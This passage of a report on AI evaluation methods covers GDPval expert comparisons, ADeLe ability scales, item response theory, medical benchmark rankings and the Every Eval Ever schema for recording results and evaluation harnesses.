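| AutomationBench-AA | Completes jobs in simulated business software, with finance as one of six areas | Share of objectives completed, or zero if the model breaks something it should have left alone |
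| AA-AnalystAgent | Answers an analyst's questions from spreadsheets and documents | Credit only if the model is right on all five attempts |

A model that completed 90% of the objectives in every job without breaking anything would score 90% on AutomationBench-AA. A model that had a 90% chance of answering an analyst's question correctly on each attempt would score about 59% on AA-AnalystAgent, because it would have to be right on all five attempts (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). Both rules are sensible, since a transfer that also deletes a customer's record should earn no credit, and an analyst needs the same right answer every time. But a bank comparing the two scores would learn little about which model was more dependable.

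The US Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, released on February 19, 2026, has almost nothing in common with these tests. It adapts a general framework from NIST and lists 230 control objectives, which more than 100 financial institutions helped to develop, according to a description quoted in the law firm Taft's summary, *AI in the Crosshairs*. A control objective is a result that a company's safeguards should achieve, which might be that a named manager approves each new use of a model. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* adds that banks answer a questionnaire about how far they have adopted AI, and that the framework sorts the controls by stage of adoption.

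The framework is not binding, but ZwillGen expects it to become an important reference for examinations, audits and supplier contracts (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). A whole industry can share it because it concerns how a bank manages its models. Two banks could meet all 230 objectives and still test their models on different questions with different scoring, so their results would not be comparable.

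### GDPval and the choice between two pieces of work

So far, each job in law and finance seems to need its own questions and its own definition of a good answer, as in medicine. The strongest counterexample is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), which used one procedure for 44 occupations. Experts compared a model's finished work with a professional's and said which was better.

GDPval draws its 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of America's gross domestic product. Within each sector, it covers the jobs that account for the most total wages and are done mostly on a computer. The list includes lawyers, nurses and audio technicians. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation, and each task was reviewed at least three times. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five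 for each occupation, and used these for its results.

Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the professional's finished work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* shows one example in full, for an audio technician on tour with a five-person band. The technician has to draw a one-page plan of the stage with every microphone, amplifier and monitor in the right place, and provide numbered lists of inputs and outputs. An average task takes a professional about seven hours.

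An expert in the same occupation then reads the request and ranks unlabelled pieces of work. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins, or sometimes the share it wins or ties.

Nobody has to define accuracy or completeness for each field, because the expert already has a view of what good work looks like. Even with identical instructions, a doctor comparing two summaries of the chart that never mentions a blood clot would mark down the one that invented a clot, while a doctor comparing two lists of possible diagnoses would mark down the one that left the clot out. This avoids the problem that made the medical checklists fail, where one heading covered different qualities in different tasks.

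The professional's work also gives the scores a common reference point. If a model wins half of its comparisons in law and half in nursing, and none are ties, experts in both fields found its work about as good as a professional's. An average score of 0.6 on MedHELM does not measure how a model's work compares with a professional's.

### How often the experts agree

Experts who compared the same two pieces of work agreed 71% of the time. To calculate this, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert preferred the professional's. Agreement between two experts is

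agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. The figure is not corrected for chance. Two experts who tossed coins and never declared a tie would agree half the time. If 50% is the right allowance for chance, 71% is equivalent to a kappa of (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.42, well short of the 0.7 that QUEST recommends. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that kappa and similar measures apply less directly to a three-point scale, although some versions of these measures handle ordered scores.

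This disagreement affects an average over hundreds of comparisons less than it affects a single verdict. But random verdicts pull a win rate towards 50%, which makes a weak model look closer to the professionals than it is. The experts also agreed less about better models, whose work is harder to tell apart from a professional's.

The comparisons were not completely blind either. Patwardhan and colleagues removed models' names from the files but left the style unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

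### From 47.6% to 84.9%

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. In the same paragraph of the original paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models had matched or beaten the professionals in "just over half" of the tasks. They corrected this to "just under half" in the revised paper for ICLR 2026.

Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. Counting ties this way can make a model look further ahead of professionals than it is, because a model that tied every comparison would score 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, shows wins alone by default. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of a newer model, does not include GDPval results.

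As models approach 100%, comparing them with professionals reveals less about further progress. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and proposed comparing new models with increasingly strong older ones. Artificial Analysis does something similar in its own version, GDPval-AA. It uses Elo, a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other, and fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, so on the usual Elo scale judges should prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) are close behind, and the margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of the three could be chance.

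However, the comparison no longer includes the professional's work, which was the common reference point. A rating of 1866 shows that a model's work is usually better than DeepSeek's, but it doesn't show whether a law firm could use that work.

### A catastrophe counts as one loss

Preferences are relative, so a model's work may be unsafe even when an expert prefers it to a professional's. The professional's work may have been worse, or the model's may have had a better layout and a wrong figure that nobody noticed.

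Serious errors also count no more than small ones, as on an accuracy leaderboard. A model that wins 62 of 100 comparisons ranks above one that wins 60, even if eight of the first model's losses would get someone hurt and all of the second model's losses are only slightly weaker work.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to grade the severity of a sample of GPT-5's losses. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a grade for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new experts thought GPT-5's work was better. These grades help answer the objection, but they do not affect the score. The researchers also did not have the professionals' work graded for severity, so it is unknown whether GPT-5 made grave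 errors more often than people do.

The omission can change whether a model is worth using. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time an expert would save by trying the model once, reviewing the result and redoing the task if it was not good enough:

time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

With GPT-5, which has a win rate of 39%, a task takes about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 for the professional alone. GPT-5 is 90 times faster than a professional if one counts only the time it takes to produce the work, but only 1.12 times faster if one includes the time spent checking and redoing it. Using a model with a win rate below about 28% would take longer than having the professional work alone.

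The same method gives a saving of about $54 per task for GPT-5. Suppose GPT-5 loses 60% of its comparisons, 3% of those losses are catastrophic and reviewers miss one catastrophe in ten. About one task in 560 would then end in an undetected catastrophe. The savings on 560 tasks are about $30,000, so an average catastrophe cost above that would cancel them out. A wrong diagnosis or a badly drafted merger agreement could easily cost more. Patwardhan and colleagues say their estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

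### What a single preference mixes together

Experts considered style, format and appearance as well as correctness. This is realistic because clients care about all of them, but the final score does not show which one decided the result. The revised paper counts the faults that experts mentioned in their written reasons, as a share of all the work they graded.

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
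|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.68% | 2.22% |
| Missing content | 3.79% | 5.40% |
| Broken formatting | 2.58% | 5.05% |

GPT-5 made slightly fewer factual errors than Claude but about twice as many formatting errors, and it ranked behind Claude overall. A company that reformats everything might reasonably prefer GPT-5. The counts are rough, because a language model sorted the experts' reasons and an expert who disliked the layout may not have checked every number. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a longer prompt, mostly about checking its formatting, its win rate rose by five points.

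AA-Briefcase, another test of office work from Artificial Analysis, rates analysis and presentation separately and checks documents against specific criteria. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher on AA-Briefcase than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with better analysis and worse presentation. On GDPval-AA, it scored about 45 points lower. Presentation may not be the reason for the lower score, since the two tests use different tasks, but a buyer who saw only the GDPval-AA result would not know that the newer model's analysis had improved on AA-Briefcase.

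### Experts in every field

GDPval can do without written criteria only because its graders know what good work looks like. For each of the 220 tasks, three experts graded each of three attempts by a model, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so a full test could take roughly 2,000 hours of experts' time. A hospital that wanted to compare five models on its own tasks would also need experts to grade the work, though on a smaller scale, each time the models changed.

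Patwardhan and colleagues offer an automated grader as a cheaper option. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. But it is based on GPT-5 and agreed less with the experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own answers. It also can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. The researchers still recommend human experts and say the grader can't fully replace them. Artificial Analysis nevertheless uses models as judges. The first version of its evaluation used only Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the current version uses a panel of models.

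Win rates also vary widely between occupations. In the first results, the best models came close to the professionals in government and retail, while every model did badly in some other sectors. The result for lawyers is therefore more useful to a law firm than the average, but it depends on only five of the published tasks, compared with 120 in Harvey's test.

The tasks are also tidier than most real work. They leave out anything that requires private data, a company's own software or conversations with colleagues, and the request normally explains exactly what to produce. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. They call GDPval a "limited, initial cut" of knowledge work and say that nobody should use its results to justify hiring or firing decisions. According to BusinessGhana's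 *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, OpenAI plans tests that cover more industries and let the model interact with people.

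## ADeLe and other attempts to measure general ability

GDPval needs new experts for every occupation. A framework could avoid this if different jobs all draw on the same few abilities. For example, to answer questions about either a contract or a patient's chart, a model has to find the relevant lines, understand them and perhaps do some arithmetic. If testers could measure how much of each ability a model has and how much a task demands, they could predict how well the model would do on an untested task. This is the strongest scientific case for a universal framework, because different fields could keep their own questions and still share a scale.

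Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a scale in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They call their method ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". *Nature* published a revised version of the paper under the same title in April 2026.

### Eighteen rubrics

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover thinking and language, such as logical reasoning, finding relevant information and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of different fields. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person. These matter because a model may answer a familiar question from memory, or fail a long one because of a single mistake, regardless of its abilities.

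Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, with three example questions at each level. One well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble she put in a basket, after Anne moved it to a box while Sally was away. The puzzle may be at level 4 for reasoning about other minds but at level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that the levels are based on how large a group of people would need to be to include someone who can answer. At level 2, a group of 100 should have more than a 95% chance of including such a person. At level 4, it would take a group of 10,000. The definition doesn't depend on any AI model, so a new model can't change what level 4 means.

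GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. It rated one question about a 58-year-old man 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences, 2 for reasoning about quantities and 0 for reasoning about other minds. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. A DeepSeek model did almost as well, with 0.83, so the method does not depend on one company's model.

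The rubrics are broad, however. The one for applied sciences covers medicine, law, education, business, agriculture and most engineering. A model that did well on medicine and poorly on law could therefore get the same rating as one with the opposite strengths.

### From answers to an ability profile

To measure a model, testers give it all the questions and plot its success rate against the level of demand, with a separate curve for each ability. Many questions demand several abilities at once, so each ability's curve uses only the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level. The question about the 58-year-old man counts towards the curve for applied sciences, at level 5, but not towards the curve for quantities.

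The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. It correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions used to plot that curve. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would reduce its accuracy to below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, so its ability would too.

The 18 abilities make up the model's profile. Zhou and colleagues illustrate how to use a profile with an example that has only four abilities. Suppose a model's abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. They would predict that the model fails and attribute the failure to that ability.

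Among the 15 models Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models that reason step by step before answering were better at logic, mathematics and finding relevant information. If newer models follow the same pattern, a small reasoning model might be good enough to summarise a patient's record, which already contains the facts, but not to suggest diagnoses, which also takes medical knowledge. The researchers did not test this.

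High ability scores are the least certain. Some are above 5, although the rubrics stop at 5+. To extend the curves that far, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model fails at level 20, and they gave this assumption half the total weight when fitting each curve. A score of 6 or 7 therefore depends partly on that assumption.

### Predicting success on new questions

One way to turn a profile into a prediction is to calculate a chance of success for each ability and average the results:

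chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − demand)))

In the example with four abilities, the chances are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their ordinary average is 0.67, and their geometric mean, which gives more weight to the low value, is 0.52. Neither predicts failure, because the three high chances offset the low one. Zhou and colleagues' main predictor is instead a random forest, a large set of decision trees that learns from a model's past results how the demands combine. It uses the 18 demands plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess.

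They judged the predictor by AUROC, which is the probability that it gave a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for two models and averages across all 15, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| | New questions from known tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
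|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe, GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| ADeLe, OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ADeLe, average | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama trained on the questions' text, average | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One rating of difficulty, average | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

ADeLe matched the specially trained Llama model on known tasks and beat it on unfamiliar ones. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training its predictor took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama.

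The last column, where ADeLe did worst, is the closest match for a hospital with a new kind of task. An average of 0.75 means that the predictor puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. The predictor made this error more often for o1, the most accurate model in the study.

The bottom row comes from Zhou and colleagues' supplement, where they had GPT-4o give each question a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5. On unseen benchmarks, the full set of ratings improved on this by only 0.05, and it did slightly worse for two of the four DeepSeek models. Much of ADeLe's success on unfamiliar tests may therefore come from recognising that some questions are hard for every model. But a developer can't use a single difficulty rating to work out which ability to improve.

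The supplement also supports the idea that a few abilities matter most. Using only six of the 19 ratings lowered the average on unseen benchmarks from 0.75 to 0.74. The most useful ratings varied between model families, so it is less clear which six to keep.

The predictions were well calibrated. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about one percentage point on known tasks, two on unseen tasks and four on unseen benchmarks. A company could therefore get a good estimate of how many of 1,000 similar jobs a model would complete, even if it couldn't tell which ones would fail.

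All of these models are old. The most capable, o1, came out in December 2024 and answered 84% of the questions correctly. A leading model from late 2026 would probably get so many right that the test could not measure its abilities well. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding harder questions and a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

### What existing benchmarks measure

The same ratings can show whether a benchmark measures what its creators intended. A test of logical reasoning should have questions that require many different levels of logical reasoning but little of any other ability. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks fail one or both requirements. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required several other abilities. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, had a narrow range of difficulty.

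In a later article, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with those they do measure. Each benchmark's score is apparently the share of its listed abilities that are both claimed and measured. SciBench, a science test, scored highest, at 40%. Nine benchmarks scored 0%, including the American law school and college admission tests (LSAT and SAT) and MedCalcBench, a set of medical calculations. None of the four abilities listed for MedCalcBench (attention, reasoning about quantities, knowledge of the formal sciences and knowledge of the natural sciences) is both claimed and measured.

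MedCalcBench may still be useful to a hospital. To work out a patient's risk of bleeding, a model has to find the right facts in a note, know the rule and add up the points. Mixing these demands is realistic in a test of medical calculation, though it is a flaw in a test of arithmetic. The audit shows which conclusions about abilities a score can support, but it doesn't measure how closely a benchmark resembles a job.

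### One ability or three?

Zhou and colleagues chose in advance which abilities to measure. Other researchers have tried to identify them with factor analysis, which looks for test scores that rise and fall together across many models. If the models that do well in algebra also do well in law and chemistry, one underlying ability may explain all three results.

The ADeLe Team describes two analyses from 2023 that found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used a similar method and found two.

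The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement to changes in the models and to a narrow choice of tests. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that all or none of them have. If every child in a class reads fluently, for instance, differences in their exam results won't show that reading is an ability. Analysts also have to decide how many factors to keep, which may explain some of the disagreement.

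Item response theory, a method from educational testing, also relies on the results of many test-takers. A common version gives the chance of a right answer as

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one point higher, its chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3.

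This looks much like ADeLe's simple formula, but ADeLe's difficulties come from raters who read the questions. Item response theory instead estimates all the difficulties and abilities together, from a table of which models got which questions right. In its standard form, it therefore can't give a difficulty for a question that no model has tried.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this theory to whole benchmarks and gives each model a single score. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on November 11, 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that November 2025 model a score of 152. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

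The index is good for tracking progress because it can place models on one scale even if they were not all given the same tests. But a score of 174 doesn't correspond to any description of what a model can do, whereas each ADeLe level comes with example questions.

The ADeLe Team mainly objects that the index depends on which models and benchmarks Epoch AI includes, so a model's score can change even if the model doesn't. Epoch AI's page on Claude Opus 4.5 may contain a small example, since it lists the best score as 173 instead of 174. One point is minor compared with the 90% interval for o1's score, which runs from 140.9 to 143.7. The team also objects that a single number hides the differences between abilities.

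A defender of the index could reply that comparisons between models often stay the same after such revisions. If every score drops by two points, the gaps between models do not change. ADeLe's own scale is not completely fixed either. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for choosing the questions behind each curve makes the results depend on how the test combines demands. A different set of questions could therefore change a model's profile, although adding another model could not.

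### Medical exams as a guide to other medical work

If medical ability were a single thing, a hospital could rank models with an exam and skip most other tests. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*. They gave 71 models 1,100 multiple-choice questions, 100 on each of 11 medical topics. They used factor analysis to remove questions that did not fit with the others on their topic, which left 645, and then used item response theory to estimate each model's ability in each topic.

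The topic scores show why one overall rank can mislead. GPT-5 came first in eight of the 11 topics, but Kimi K2, which was twelfth overall, scored 2.04 in communication skills compared with GPT-5's 1.05, on a scale where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. This gap is uncertain because only 31 communication questions remained after the factor analysis. The scores also depend on which models are in the study. Adding many stronger models would lower GPT-5's score of 2.95 in cardiovascular medicine, even though its knowledge of the subject would be unchanged.

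Luo and colleagues then compared their overall ranking with rankings from other medical tests. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The p-value is the chance of getting a tau at least as far from zero as the one observed if the rankings were unrelated.

| Other test | Models in both | Tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
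| MedHELM | 6 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Medical safety | 14 | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |
| HealthBench | 8 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Writing clinical notes | 14 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Summarising clinical notes | 14 | −0.28 | 0.19 |

The 14 models form 91 pairs. For writing notes, the exam ranking put 60 pairs in the same order as the other test and 31 in the opposite order. For summarising notes, it agreed on only 33 pairs and disagreed on 58, so a hospital choosing a summariser would have done better by reversing the exam ranking.

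The samples are too small to establish that models with more medical knowledge write worse summaries. Neither result for notes would be unusual if the rankings were unrelated. The HealthBench result comes from only eight models and also misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Luo and colleagues call it significant because they set their threshold at 0.10. Still, nothing in the table supports a hospital choosing a summariser by its exam results, which is consistent with MedHELM's finding that rankings shift between tests.

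Luo and colleagues take the negative result as confirmation that their method measures medical reasoning rather than general language skill. They may be right, but they also count high correlations with other tests as evidence for the method, so it is unclear what result would have counted against it.

The choice of task also mattered much more than the statistical method. Ranking the models by plain accuracy gave the same correlation with HealthBench as item response theory and a slightly higher one with note writing (0.34 versus 0.32). Item response theory did better in four of the six comparisons that Luo and colleagues called significant and tied in the other two, but the gains were small and no single gain was statistically significant.

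ADeLe suggests why exam scores might poorly predict how well a model summarises medical records. Exam questions demand a lot of medical knowledge, while summarising a record mostly demands finding the important facts and expressing them well. The current version is poorly suited to testing this explanation, because only about 290 questions contributed to the curve for verbal expression, compared with about 7,000 for knowledge of applied sciences. A better test would be to rate several hundred real summarisation tasks with the rubrics, predict which ones each model would fail, and have doctors check the summaries.

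### What a level of ability leaves out

To plot a success curve, someone first has to mark each answer right or wrong. This is easy for a calculation, but two readers who need different facts may disagree about whether a summary is right. ADeLe can use either reader's verdict but provides no way to choose between them, so each hospital would still need its own definition of success.

The curves also count all failures equally, as plain accuracy does. An ability profile could help a hospital estimate how often a model will fail, but the hospital would need other evidence about how much harm the failures cause, whether doctors notice them and whether the model saves time.

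Ability does not cover behavioural tendencies either. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, at $15, compared with $10 and $5. A very cautious model might take the $10 and a reckless one might gamble on the $500, even if both could calculate these averages.

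In item response theory, more ability never lowers the chance of success, but a model can be too cautious or too reckless. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that the chance of success is highest in an "ideal band" between the extremes. A language model reads each question and estimates where that question's band begins and ends, much as GPT-4o rated demands for ADeLe.

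They tested four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, attitude to risk, sociability, and readiness to answer without knowing enough. They pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other of these tendencies, then gave them questions easy enough that ability would not decide the result. Tendencies measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining tendencies with abilities gave better predictions than either alone.

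Going beyond the recorded evidence can improve a list of possible diagnoses but spoil a summary of a patient's chart. Both tasks could use the same scale for this tendency, with the ideal band in a different place for each, although the experiments did not involve medicine.

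## Every Eval Ever and shared formats for reporting results

ADeLe and similar scales are meant to make scores on different tests comparable. A common format for recording results has the more modest goal of helping readers tell which scores they can fairly compare. Even two scores for the same model on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because testers use different evaluation harnesses, the software that sends questions to a model, reads its answers and computes the score.

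### One exam, three ways to read the answers

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower there on MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice exam, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company investigated by running eight models through three harnesses: the code from MMLU's creators at Berkeley, HELM, and the leaderboard's own harness, from the nonprofit EleutherAI.

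The questions were the same and the prompts were almost identical. The main difference was how the software read the answers. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the three harnesses used these probabilities differently:

- Berkeley's code compared only the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most probable one as the answer.
- HELM let the model write freely and gave credit only if it wrote the right letter.
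- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each with its letter and its text.

Suppose the right answer is A, and the model gives A the highest probability of the four letters, but its most probable next word is "Zygote". Berkeley's code scores this as correct, and HELM scores it as incorrect. With EleutherAI's harness, the result depends on how the four answers are worded.

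| Model | Berkeley | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B ranked third with two of the harnesses and first with the other. Falcon 7B did little better than guessing with Berkeley's code but beat LLaMA 7B with EleutherAI's. Volunteers then changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard.

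Such gaps are harder to explain when developers don't publish their methods. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites Google's Gemini, which scored 71.8% on MMLU in Google's paper and 65.2% when outside researchers tested it. It adds that many developers reveal too little about their prompts for others to recreate them.

### Larger gaps for agents

On simple exams, the problem seems to have shrunk. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, when tested with various prompts and temperatures. (Temperature controls how random a model's answers are.) The exam has only 198 questions, so chance could explain the difference.

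The gaps are much larger for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. An agent needs a scaffold, sometimes called a harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, with one scaffold and 55.4% with another. Papers often present gains of two to four points between models as meaningful progress.

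The scaffold can even reverse the ranking of two models. *Every Eval Ever* includes these results from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |

A company that saw only the first row would choose Opus 4.5, and one that saw only the second would choose Opus 4.1.

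The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts and found that some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing.

One response is to run every test on the same software. *AgentCompass* (2026) does this for agents, and some of its scores are higher than the official ones and others are lower. But it also adds another harness for testers to choose from. *Every Eval Ever* instead keeps the existing harnesses and records which one produced each score.

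### What a record contains

The project began in February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Its core is a schema, a list of fields with fixed names and meanings, in five blocks. An invented record might look like this:

| Block | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | A university with no ties to the developer ran the test itself |
| Model | example/tutor-7b, on the university's own computers |
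| Generation settings | Temperature 0, at most 512 tokens (pieces of words) per answer |
| Result | 0.81 on GSM8K by exact match, where higher is better and 1 is perfect; standard error 0.018, from 500 questions |
| Item-level data | Question 17: the prompt, the correct answer (42), the model's answer (24) and the score (0) |

The record also names the harness and its version. The source matters because a developer has an interest in a high score. Readers need the note that higher is better because a score of 0.31 could be good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but poor on a programming test.

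The result block can also reveal that two measures share a name. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

perplexity = e^(total loss / number of units)

The loss is a penalty for poor predictions. Some software uses tokens as the units and some uses words. For Llama 2 7B, the result is 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. An engineer who compressed this model, measured 8.79 and compared it with a published 5.47 might conclude that compression had damaged the model, even if it had done no harm.

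Most fields are optional. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that this keeps valuable but incomplete results in the system. When two records conflict, the repository keeps both, and its maintainers don't decide which is correct. LLaMA 65B can therefore have one record with a score of 63.7 and another with a score of 48.8, each with the name of its harness.

The schema only partly covers multi-agent systems and votes in which people choose between answers. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a reviewer also points out that it has no field to mark a score as the total for a whole suite.

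### Two hundred thousand results with many blanks

By May 4, 2026, the repository held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Programs called converters translate the output of HELM, EleutherAI's harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI into the shared format. Contributors have written additional converters for public leaderboards. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers.

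The table shows how often some fields are filled in, with each of the 31 source formats given equal weight.

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model's name | 100% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of an answer | 23% |

If every result counts equally, the service that ran the model is missing or unknown for 98% of results. Readers of these records often can't tell why two scores differ.

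A shared format doesn't ensure that contributors use the same names either. The project's list of its 25 most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", so the total of 22,235 models probably includes duplicates. Converters can also introduce errors. If EleutherAI's harness provides no score for a question, the converter records a zero and marks the answer wrong, so anyone who reanalyses those records could mistake a missing score for a wrong answer.

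The records are already useful for finding hidden differences between evaluation runs. *Every Eval Ever* reran three models on 14 of HELM's benchmarks and compared each answer's score with the official one. On a test that asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the official run and the rerun each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but no questions in common. An update to a data-handling program had changed the order of the rows from which HELM drew its sample. Matching questions by their content revealed the mismatch, whereas matching them by ID number would have meant comparing answers to different questions.

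On another benchmark, the official run gave one model zeros for blank answers. The model had written answers, but each began with a line break, which HELM treated as the end. The new records showed the answers were blank, but the team had to search HELM's own files to find out why.

Sharing results also saves money. The team estimates that rerunning all the tests in the repository would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and an LLM judge. This assumes short questions and answers, so the true cost could be much higher.

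### Evaluation Cards and the gaps they reveal

Few hospital managers will want to read raw records. Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards to present the records from *Every Eval Ever* together with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. They also match different spellings of the same model's name. Each card covers four questions:

- Could someone else rerun the test?
- How complete is the benchmark's documentation?
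- Who reported the score?
- Do scores from other setups or organisations agree?

Researchers can see exactly which settings are missing. For everyone else, the default view uses plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

The team applied the cards to about 102,000 results. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to rerun the test. For ordinary tests, the only details required were the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Where both a developer and an outside tester had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records had none of these details and the outside testers' had 16.6% of them. Some developers may have published the settings in places that the converters don't read, but a reader who relies on the repository still won't see them.

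The median benchmark had three of its 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). That figure partly reflects the size of an existing collection of benchmark descriptions, from which the cards take much of their documentation. The collection covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so more than half had no description to draw on.

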